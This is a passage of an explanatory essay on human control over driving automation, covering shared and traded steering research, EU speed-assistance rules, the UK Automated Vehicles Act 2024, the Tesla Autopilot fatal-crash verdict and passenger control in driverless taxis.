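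The driver and the software can also conflict. If the software plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay behind a lorry, they will push against each other. Better prediction of drivers' intentions would make this rarer but could not rule it out. In a study of cars on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because of discomfort.

De Winter's most striking evidence concerns emergency steering. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) had a simulated car swerve to avoid a pedestrian. In the traded version they disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not interfere. In the shared versions the driver and the motor both steered, with either strong or weak guidance from the motor. The researchers also made the automation steer into oncoming traffic, to see what happened when it was wrong. De Winter supposes that real automation would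 be right in 99% of emergencies and steer the wrong way in 1%. On that basis he calculates how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

Nearly all the extra collisions happen because the driver steers badly while the car is steering well. If the car usually steers well, letting drivers override it leads to more deaths.

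But the 99% is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. De Winter says that automation would still do better if it were right only 75% of the time. Automation alone would then cause about 250 collisions in 1,000 emergencies. His figures imply that strong guidance would do worse than that only if drivers crashed in more than about 86% of the cases where the car steered the wrong way. That is possible, since Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that strong guidance may be too hard to override when the automation fails. If so, the drivers were barely sharing control, and the study is weak evidence against guidance they could have overridden.

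Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate, because automatic braking acts only at the last moment, when the driver can no longer do anything useful. De Winter accuses him of using a definition to exclude a counterexample. Abbink has a point about the definition of shared control, but emergency systems still matter for the zero-sum assumption. A brake that comes on 0.8 seconds before impact gives the car more control without taking away any that the driver could still have used.

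### When to share and when to trade

Petermeijer thinks both sides have chosen examples that favour their own view. Abbink assumes complicated roads and unreliable automation, while de Winter assumes simpler roads or automation that will soon handle complicated ones. Trading control is better in simple surroundings, where the system can warn the driver early. Sharing control is better in moderately complex surroundings, where the system's limits are hard to predict, because the driver can correct an error as it happens. In the most complex places, such as a crowded city centre, the driver may have to drive without either.

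This is a sensible compromise, but Petermeijer presents it as a hypothesis. He also points out that nobody has shown that a driver with her hands on the wheel keeps paying attention to the road. What counts as complex depends on the machine. Driverless taxis already operate on some city streets that would have been far too complex for earlier systems.

He and his colleagues compared traded and shared control on a test track in 2022, using the same software for both. The car's planned path ran uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could steer wider without switching it off, but they had to push against the motor. Both could be annoying, but drivers preferred shared control.

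*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator trial in which 24 people from Delft University of Technology wore a virtual-reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way road, and participants had a steering wheel but no pedals. They had to overtake slower vehicles with traffic coming towards them. In every automated run, the software followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and it gave no warning.

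Each participant did four runs with shared steering and four with traded steering. In the traded version, the car's steering switched off when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, a tenth of what Nadia had to hold in the example above. It began to return after the driver had eased off for a second. With shared steering, participants reacted sooner, needed less peak force and left more time before a possible collision. The comparison of reaction times is slightly unreliable, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two versions.

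Shared steering did not reduce how much driver and car pushed back and forth, and the more they did, the less participants felt that the car had understood them. The car was not responding to any participant's intentions, because it was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. So a driver's sense of partnership may depend on how well the forces are tuned, and may be little evidence that the car is responding to her intentions.

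Some participants reported that when forces opposed their intentions, the car seemed to be taking control away instead of sharing it. One felt less responsible when the shared wheel seemed to force certain moves. People who reacted later tended to report more control, and George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like doing something. They treat the findings as preliminary because the study had 24 young volunteers, all of whom knew that the automation might fail. But the results suggest that drivers' reports of feeling in control are a poor measure of whether they are in control.

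### Intelligent speed assistance in the EU

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works out the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both, then warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made ISA compulsory for new types of vehicle from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). Manufacturers can choose among four kinds of feedback:

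- a visual warning followed by a sound
- a visual warning followed by a vibrating accelerator pedal
- a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot
- a speed control function, which tries to hold the car at or below the limit

These arrangements give the driver and the car different roles. A beep only warns the driver, who still does everything herself. A pedal that pushes back is shared control, like the haptic steering wheel, and she can press through the resistance. With speed control, the car limits its own speed until she overrides it.

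All four controls must let the driver override them. Under the regulation, ISA must not affect drivers' ability to exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers must also be able to switch ISA off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car. EU law also requires that drivers be able to override automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping, even where de Winter would prefer the machine to have the final decision.

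The European Commission describes the driver as "always in full control" of the car's speed. A critic in Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently* foresees a time when the car decides what people can and can't do. In the same article, Jack Cousens of the AA, a British motoring organisation, replies that ISA is only advisory and that the driver can turn it off. He is right that drivers can override it, but not every system is only advisory, since the EU rules also allow cars that limit their own speed. The Commission's phrase also slightly overstates the driver's control, because the driver may have to push against a stiff pedal or switch something off at the start of every trip, though for most people this is a small inconvenience.

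Overriding ISA for a moment is different from switching it off. If Nadia presses through the pedal to get past a tractor, the system is still on when she slows down, but if she switches it off because it beeps, she loses its help for the rest of the trip. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wanted the rules to make this difference clearer by requiring a sequence of actions to switch ISA off. It also wanted them to exclude sounds and vibrating pedals, citing a survey by the carmakers' own association in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system with acoustic warnings. Despite this risk of disuse, the final rules kept the beep.

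### Systems that drivers can and can't override

People override speed assistance for different reasons. *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability* surveyed 121 drivers about whether they would do it and why. Some of their reasons concerned handling the car responsibly and avoiding a crash, while others concerned saving time and enjoying fast driving. The survey covered intentions rather than actual behaviour, but it shows that an override is hard to judge because a driver who presses the pedal may be acting out of caution or impatience.

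Estimates from trials and field tests suggest that a speed limiter that nobody can override would prevent three to ten times as many crashes as a system that only gives advice. Putting one in every car might cut fatal crashes by 25 to 50%. A large difference is to be expected, since an advisory system does least for the drivers who most want to speed, who can ignore it.

Those ranges are wide, which is a reason for caution. They are projections of what would happen if every car had a limiter, which no country has tried. They also compare compulsory limiters with advice alone, and provide little information about the intermediate option, a limiter that the driver can override. Researchers in Britain have tested ISA over 355,000 miles of driving, using satellite navigation to identify the speed limit and adjust the accelerator. Two advisory bodies then recommended voluntary fitting, according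 to RoadSafe's *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, which adds that the system might increase fuel consumption on roads with a 30 mph limit.

Better evidence about overrides should exist by now. The European Commission required manufacturers to report how much of the time drivers had each kind of ISA switched on, and how often they observed or overrode the limit. The reports were due every six months for two years, starting in July 2024. They could show whether more drivers leave the system on and observe the limit when the pedal pushes back than when the car beeps.

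More effective speed controls tend to be less acceptable to the public. Essential Evidence 4 Scotland's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) summarises interviews with people involved in British road safety and transport. Even those who favoured a system that intervenes often expected drivers to find it less acceptable, and half of them thought advisory ISA could come first to build trust.

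### Speed limiters and emergencies

The moral case for compulsory speed limiters starts with the risk that speeding imposes on pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who haven't agreed to it. States already punish speeding for that reason. If preventing this harm justifies fines, it should also justify a device that prevents more of it.

*Need for speed*, a paper in applied ethics, defends compulsory speed limiters on the general principle that the state should regulate a product's design when four conditions hold: regulation would greatly reduce the harm that users do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm; the illegal use ought to be illegal; people could still put the product to all its significant lawful uses; and there is no better way to prevent the harm. Drivers with a limiter could still go everywhere they went before, and police cars, ambulances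 and fire engines would be exempt.

One objection to speed limiters is that ordinary drivers have emergencies too. Suppose Nadia is behind a lorry doing 80 km/h on a two-way road with a limit of 100, and she has to gain 60 metres on it to get past. At 100 km/h this takes about 11 seconds, and she needs roughly 600 metres of clear road if oncoming traffic is also doing 100. At 120 km/h it takes about 5 seconds and 330 metres. If she misjudges the gap and a car appears, a limiter that holds her to 100 could keep her on the wrong side of the road for longer.

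Supporters of limiters reply that Nadia can usually brake and drop back behind the lorry, and that she should wait for a longer gap if she knows her car won't exceed 100. Simulator experiments suggest that drivers with limiters do overtake less. Supporters add that training could help, as could a display that shows whether a gap in the traffic is long enough. They also argue that if limiters prevent many more deaths than they cause, a few cases in which speed would have saved someone are not enough reason to reject them.

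Supporters can also argue from fairness that drivers, who get the benefits of driving and impose much of its risk on others, should accept some added risk to themselves if this makes other people safer. This argument works well for the risk to Nadia, but not for the risk to the people in the oncoming car, who are also third parties and whom the limiter might put in more danger. To justify that risk, supporters have to appeal to the overall number of lives saved.

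Hurrying to a hospital is a weaker reason to speed than it feels. If Nadia heard that her father was dying, she would badly want to break the limit. But driving at 130 km/h instead of the 100 km/h limit would save her less than three minutes over 20 kilometres, and strangers along the road would bear part of the risk. She would have a stronger reason to speed if a passenger were bleeding heavily, because three minutes might matter and an ambulance might not arrive in time. Many legal systems would excuse her for speeding in that case. If so, a limiter with no override would block a significant lawful use of the car, which the principle in *Need for speed* doesn't allow.

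Errors about the limit seem to be a more serious problem than emergencies, because they would affect people who weren't trying to speed. The system acts on its own estimate of the limit, which may be wrong. EU rules tolerate some known errors. For example, in a country where limits vary by region, a manufacturer may let the system use the more common one everywhere. In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, called for reform of ISA testing (Salisbury, 2026, *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*). If Nadia's car wrongly registers a 50 km/h limit on a motorway, she can ignore a beep or push through a stiff pedal, but a limiter with no override would hold her at 50 among faster lorries.

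Another objection is that limiters leave less room for moral choice, because a driver who can't speed gets no credit for keeping to the limit. This is true, but the loss is small, since she still has to decide how closely to follow a cyclist, whether to look at her phone and whether to let someone out of a side road. It would be strange to keep a danger to pedestrians so that drivers could exercise self-restraint. A limiter may even serve the values of a driver who wants to obey the limit but keeps drifting over it, much as people sometimes commit themselves in advance to a choice they might not stick to.

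An override that takes effort to use would meet many of these objections. A stiff pedal would let Nadia finish overtaking or exceed a limit the car has misread, but would still discourage her from speeding all the way to work. It would be less effective than a hard limiter, because the car can't detect why she is pressing. The right stiffness depends on how often drivers would override for good reasons and how often for bad ones, and nobody yet has reliable figures for either.

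The EU may be moving towards firmer speed controls. *Pípanie bola len predohra* (Petrík, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Commission was considering a new generation of ISA that could reduce engine power. Auto Świat's *Nie zmusili kierowców do przepisowej jazdy* described leaked plans for cars to brake when they exceed the speed limit, starting in 2030. A car that brakes can still let the driver override it by pressing firmly on the accelerator. The EU would have to change the 2019 regulation to remove the override, because the regulation guarantees that drivers can go faster than the system prompts.

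## Handing over the driving in law

A driver using speed assistance is still the driver, so there is little doubt about who is responsible for the driving. Responsibility is less clear when the car does everything for part of a trip. Legislators can settle the question in advance, as the British Parliament did in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Otherwise, courts decide after a crash. In August 2025, for example, a Miami jury divided the fault for a young woman's death between a driver and Tesla.

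### Authorising a car to drive itself

Under the British scheme, a car is self-driving in law only if the Secretary of State for Transport authorises it, whatever the company calls it. It must first pass a "self-driving test", which requires that it can travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, without anyone watching the road ready to step in. Nadia's lane centering could never pass, however well it steered, because she has to supervise it.

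According to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, each authorisation must specify how to switch the feature on and off, where and when the car passes the test, and whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge". A car could therefore count as self-driving only on motorways.

Each authorised car also needs an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for how the car drives, and the law firm SHMA notes that a public register must name it. If the car drives badly, the government can suspend the authorisation, fine the company or order it to fix the problem.

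Ministers must set out in a Statement of Safety Principles how safe such cars have to be. The Act requires them to aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They must consult businesses, road users and safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement.

The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK broadly supported it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government had announced in 2025 that it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses before then under a separate permit scheme. So as of late 2026, the rules for users-in-charge have been enacted, but drivers can't yet rely on them.

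### The user-in-charge

Suppose the scheme is in force and Nadia switches on an authorised motorway feature. Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), makes her the user-in-charge while the feature is on and she is in the car, in a position to control it but not controlling it. If the car speeds or cuts in front of a lorry, she commits no offence. Her immunity covers the way the car is driven, including its signals and lights.

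Her immunity also continues briefly after she takes over. Suppose the car leaves the motorway too fast and she grabs the wheel a second before it crosses a red light. She is still immune if the car's earlier driving caused the offence and she then did what a careful and competent driver could do in the circumstances.

For other purposes, she still counts as the driver. Her immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she must have a licence and stay sober even if she never touches the wheel. She is responsible for unpaid tolls, and for a badly parked car if she chooses to leave it there. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised area. If the car is obviously dangerous when she switches the feature on, she commits a new offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

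The all-or-nothing rule therefore applies only to criminal liability for the way the car is driven. At any moment, Nadia either has that liability or she doesn't, and no provision makes her partly liable. But she has most of a driver's other duties in either case. For example, a drunk user-in-charge breaks driving law because she may have to take over, whereas a drunk passenger in the back of a taxi does not.

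She can't escape those duties by moving to the back seat to sleep. The law would still treat her as the driver until someone took her place or the feature was switched off. She would also no longer be in a position to control the car, which is part of the definition her immunity depends on.

### The demand to take back control

When the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", and the user-in-charge has until the end of a "transition period" to take control. This is traded control with a legal deadline. Suppose Nadia is the user-in-charge, the demand comes at 10:20:00 and the period lasts ten seconds. She is immune if the car crosses a solid white line at 10:20:09, but responsible if it does so at 10:20:11, even if she has not yet taken control.

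However, the Act requires the car to be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, for example by coming to a stop. If an offence results from its failure to do so, she keeps her immunity. Otherwise she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended, which she could hardly do without the car's records.

Whether the deadline is fair depends on how long people need to take over. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a motorway simulator and asked them to take over from the automation at various points, with no emergency. The drivers watched the road in one drive and read in the other, and their median takeover times were about 4.6 and 6.1 seconds respectively. But individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and at 70 mph a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

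Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a shorter average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and slower with a phone or tablet in their hands. An average is the wrong basis for a legal deadline, because a period equal to the median time would end before half the drivers had taken over.

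Drivers who take back the wheel may also not drive well at first. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering was steady again. Simulator volunteers know that nothing can hurt them and that somebody will probably ask them to take over, so these times may not match those on real roads. But they suggest that drivers regain their ability gradually, even though Nadia becomes liable for new mistakes at a single moment.

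An exact moment of handover is still defensible, because a court has to be able to say who was responsible at 10:20:11. Whether it is fair depends mostly on how long the driver has to respond and how well the car copes if nobody does. International rules for motorway lane-keeping systems usually give the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. That would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but not for the slowest.

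### Cars with no user in charge

A driverless taxi has nobody inside who could take over, and its passengers have none of a driver's duties. It needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey, in addition to the company responsible for its driving. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by the British road-safety charity PACTS, describes this operator as looking after the non-driving side of the trip.

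An owner can't get the same freedom by leaving the driver's seat empty. If Nadia sent her motorway car home on its own, she would commit the offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight, unless she had good reason to think the journey was properly overseen.

| Who or what is driving | Who answers for the way the car drives | What the person inside must do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, with or without assistance | Driver | Drive, or supervise the assistance |
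| Authorised feature, before the transition period ends | The authorised company | Stay fit to drive and respond to a demand |
| Nobody has taken over by the end of the period | User-in-charge, unless the car fails to deal with this safely | Take control |
| Authorised feature with no user in charge | The authorised company, with a licensed operator overseeing the trip | Nothing, as a passenger |

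Criminal immunity doesn't determine who compensates an injured person. The victims of a crash in Florida had to sue, but under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### What George McGee and Autopilot did

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, which makes it an SAE Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. He was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

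The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial ruling, sets out the remaining facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it, though the car continued to steer.

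Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked beyond it. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away and McGee was looking at the floor. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 1.9 seconds to take over.

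The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

McGee had taken back control of the speed and left the steering to the car. The override protects drivers when a speed limiter makes a mistake, but in his case it removed some of the car's protection against his own mistakes. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency brake.

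McGee accepted that it was his job to notice stop signs, but he testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switches itself off because the driver has ignored its warnings to pay attention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. One strikeout came on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla had recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

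Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Nobody showed that McGee had seen it, though he had probably watched other videos about the car's features.

### The case for and against Tesla's liability

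Tesla asked the judge to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee had caused the crash. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the judge refused because McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, given what he had expected Autopilot to do. She let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go to the jury but dismissed those about faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

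The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, monitored drivers' attention better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that no car would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

This is a good reply on braking, since the plaintiffs' own expert never concluded that the emergency brake should have come on. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), a later brief for Tesla, adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may cause a collision behind it.

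This reply is weaker on attention. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because McGee couldn't have resumed Autopilot so soon. Tesla called this speculation, and nobody can know whether he would still have reached for his phone while steering himself. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. But Tesla had seen McGee ignore its warnings 23 times, which was unusually good evidence that another warning wouldn't be enough.

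### The verdict and the damages

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It was the first time anyone had held Tesla partly liable for the misuse of Autopilot, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025). McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, but the jury still had to assign him a percentage because Florida law generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share.

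| | Losses found by the jury | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's father | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The other $86.43 million is McGee's share, which Tesla doesn't owe. His settlement is confidential, so the public doesn't know how much of that sum the victims received.

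The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total Tesla owed to $242.57 million. These damages punish a defendant rather than compensate the victims. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that the judge told jurors to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how bad its misconduct was and how much money it had. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

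The fault percentages may also affect the punitive damages. The Florida rule on which Tesla relies caps these at three times the compensatory damages awarded. Tesla argues that this means three times its own share, or $127.71 million. If the cap is instead based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million, and the punitive award is well within it. Tesla points out that under the second reading, a company 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss would pay $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. That result is strange, but less so if punitive damages are meant to punish what the company did rather than its share of the loss.

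In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

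The same percentages can have very different effects depending on who sues. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person who died was the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver found 67% responsible would get nothing from Tesla in most states. This would be so even though Tesla's design was just as defective.

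### Whether responsibility is a fixed amount

The percentages add up to 100 because the law requires it. Compensation for a given loss is zero-sum. The court has a $129 million loss to allocate, and McGee or the victims must bear whatever part Tesla doesn't owe.

A driver who hands over the driving doesn't necessarily hand over the blame. Kaiserman (2021), in *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"*, argues against the idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. On this view, how responsible someone is depends on that person, the outcome and the connection between them, not on how responsible anyone else is.

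If a careless mechanic had disconnected the car's emergency brake without McGee's knowledge, a jury might have assigned 50% of the fault to McGee, 25% to Tesla and 25% to the mechanic. McGee's share would have fallen by 17 percentage points, even though his actions and beliefs were the same. It would be odd for him to tell Angulo that he was less to blame than he had thought because a mechanic was also at fault.

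Sometimes one party's blame does fall as another's rises. If Tesla's marketing led McGee to believe that the car would stop, his mistake is more understandable and Tesla has more to answer for. His blame would fall because being misled is an excuse, not because the total amount of blame is fixed. It would be only a partial excuse, since McGee knew that he was supposed to watch the road.

Total blame can also be zero. If a sound tyre bursts and the car kills someone, there may be nobody to blame, though someone still has to bear the loss. But two parties can also both be fully to blame. If McGee and Tesla each did something seriously wrong without which Benavides Leon would have lived, then finding Tesla responsible does not reduce McGee's responsibility. The law already allows for this to some extent, since the jury could punish Tesla without working out how much less McGee deserved.

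### Meaningful human control

If responsibility isn't a fixed amount, several people may be responsible for what one car does, and it helps to know what connects them to the car's behaviour. Meaningful human control, the standard that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply to driving, is the best-known attempt to describe that connection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, in response to a debate about weapons that select their own targets. Its first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons. The second, tracing, is that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

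Neither condition requires anyone to be steering. An engineer who makes a car stop at stop signs influences what it does at thousands of junctions, possibly years later. So does a manager who decides which roads the software will work on. The "system" also includes the people who operate it, so a car that can't respond to stop signs may still satisfy the tracking condition if its driver reliably responds to them.

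On Card Sound Road, where McGee crashed, the system failed that condition. The reason to stop was clear, and the car had detected the sign, but Autopilot wasn't built to act on it and McGee wasn't looking. His 23 strikeouts suggest that he and the car together had been unreliable for months.

Tracing is harder to judge. McGee knew that he was responsible for the driving but was wrong about what the car could do. Tesla's engineers understood the car's abilities much better, but the company maintained that the driver was responsible. If no single person had both kinds of understanding, the condition wasn't met. Even then, people can be at fault for putting a car on the road without making sure that someone is in a position to answer for it. The British Act helps prevent such a gap by requiring a named company to answer for the driving before the car is allowed to drive itself, but naming a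 company doesn't ensure that anyone there understands the software.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous. A person's reasons may be the considerations that motivate them or the considerations that count in favour of an action. Suppose Nadia is late and wants to drive fast past a school, but the car slows down because children are crossing. The car is under human control only on the second reading, because it responds to a good reason to slow down rather than to her motive for speeding.

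Veluwenkamp adopts the second reading, which fits better with the theory of responsibility behind the idea. That seems right for safety, since a car should not respond to its driver's impatience. But a car could then count as under human control even if it constantly overruled its occupant.

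## Choosing the journey without driving

The passenger in a driverless taxi can have the car pull over, but can't steer it or set its speed. If Nadia takes one to the hospital, she can't decide how close it passes to a cyclist or how hard it brakes, but she still decides whether to travel, when to leave and where to go. These are strategic decisions in Michon's scheme. Such trips are now routine in some American cities. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

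### What a passenger can decide

Suppose Nadia lives in a city where Waymo operates. She enters the hospital as her destination and either takes the next car or chooses a pickup time. According to Waymo's *Announcements*, she can add up to four stops, and if she changes her destination, the app shows her the new price. If the car stops somewhere inconvenient, she can tell it to move ahead and find another spot nearby.

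She has much less say over the route. Waymo tells riders that its software plans the route in advance and may change it during the trip, for example to avoid a busy intersection. According to *Freeway routes*, she can preview the route before she books, but only some riders have access to trips on freeways. If she would rather take the coast road, she could add a stop there for a small fee. In *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), Waymo promises riders "more control over their ride", but this means control of things like the air conditioning. The voice assistant in its newest cars can send the car a request to pull over but has no other influence on its movement or route.

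Nadia can end the ride early by tapping a button, and the car then looks for a safe place to stop, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. At Zoox, a rival company, a staff member first speaks to the passengers to confirm the request (Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025)). Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but it has a stop button on the ceiling. In an emergency, passengers can also pull the door lever all the way up, which makes the car stop in its lane or, at high speed, possibly pull over. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident.

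A passenger can make the car stop but can't make it go. A stop button would have been no use to a woman named Amina when pedestrians stood in front of her Waymo and it wouldn't move. She felt "powerless", according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. She called the support line, where the operator had already seen the situation through the car's cameras. A human driver might have backed away.

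Waymo also limits which journeys are possible. Nadia can't travel outside its service area, and Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* lists bad weather and technical problems among the reasons she might not get a car. She also can't send one to bring her father home, because Waymo requires the person who books a ride to be in the car. If she goes to fetch him, the car drives off instead of waiting outside, and may pick up someone else. Waymo saves her itinerary for at most 30 minutes, after which she has to pay the base fare again.

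Passengers in ordinary taxis don't drive either, but they can ask the driver to take another road, slow down or wait outside a chemist's. They can therefore lose some control when they switch to a driverless taxi. That loss comes from the service's design as much as from automation, since a company could offer a choice of routes or a gentler style of driving. Where both kinds of taxi are available, passengers may be able to choose between them. Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) explains that a rider in those cities who is matched with a Waymo must either accept the match or decline it and travel with a human driver.

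### Passengers who can't drive

Driverless cars could do the most for people who can't drive. Suppose Nadia's father leaves hospital with eyesight too poor for driving. Lane centering and other systems that need a driver to supervise them are no use to him. A driverless taxi could take him to his check-ups without Nadia.

Some of what he would need already exists. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes an app that works with screen readers, directions to the car by sound and vibration, and a chime the car plays to help riders find it. He could choose full spoken announcements during the trip and ask for a pickup on his side of the street. For deaf passengers, the screens show whatever the car announces.

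But these features vary between companies. A blind reviewer on AppleVis, a website for blind and partially sighted users of Apple products, was an early user of Waymo's and Tesla's taxis and is enthusiastic about driverless cars. They found Zoox's app unusable with Apple's screen reader because few of its buttons had clear labels. This is one person's experience of one version of the app, and the company could fix the labels. Still, it shows that an inaccessible app can stop a blind person from ordering a car that could drive them.

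Wheelchair users have gained less. Waymo's wheelchair-accessible vehicles are "manually driven, not autonomous", and their drivers help passengers in and out and secure the chair. Someone who can get into an ordinary seat and fold the wheelchair has more choice. Zoox asks riders to keep a folded wheelchair on the cabin floor, and Tesla says the Cybercab's trunk can fit, for example, one small, folded wheelchair. Neither option is much help to someone with a heavy powered wheelchair, or to a frail person with nobody to lift a folding one.

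Age also matters for young passengers. In Phoenix and Nashville, teenagers from 13 to 17 can ride alone in a Waymo with a parent's permission. When the scheme began, for those aged 14 and over, Claims Journal (2025) reported that parents could follow a trip if the teenager chose to share it. The Cybercab doesn't admit children under 13, even with an adult.

The benefit is hard to measure. Waymo's half a million weekly rides include trips by people who could have driven their own car, and the total doesn't separate them from trips by people who can't drive. Even with a count of blind or elderly passengers, we would need to know how they travelled before. If Nadia's father could already afford a human-driven taxi whenever he wanted, a driverless taxi would add little to where he could go, though he might like having the car to himself. It would add much more if taxis were expensive or scarce,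 or if he had been relying on Nadia to take time off work.

### Deciding how to drive and freedom through mobility

Santoni de Sio and Fossa object to the usual way of thinking about a driver's autonomy, which is to start from SAE's levels and count whatever driving the system leaves to the person. They start from the person instead, and ask which kinds of automation would support the things that make autonomy valuable. Building on a 2020 report by a group of experts for the European Commission, they distinguish between deciding how to drive and being free to pursue a good life through mobility. (They also discuss people's power to influence transport policy.)

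Santoni de Sio and Fossa's argument about deciding how to drive favours partial automation. If the moral decisions in driving, such as how much room to give a cyclist, properly belong to the driver, the car should let the driver make them. A fully self-driving car could at best let its occupant choose settings in advance, and they doubt that this is enough.

Settings might well be enough for many decisions. Before setting off, Nadia could tell the car to leave cyclists two metres of room, and it would probably do so more consistently than she does. But she couldn't decide in advance whether to let a particular van out of a side road. Whether passengers should be free to choose settings that put other people at risk is also partly a public question.

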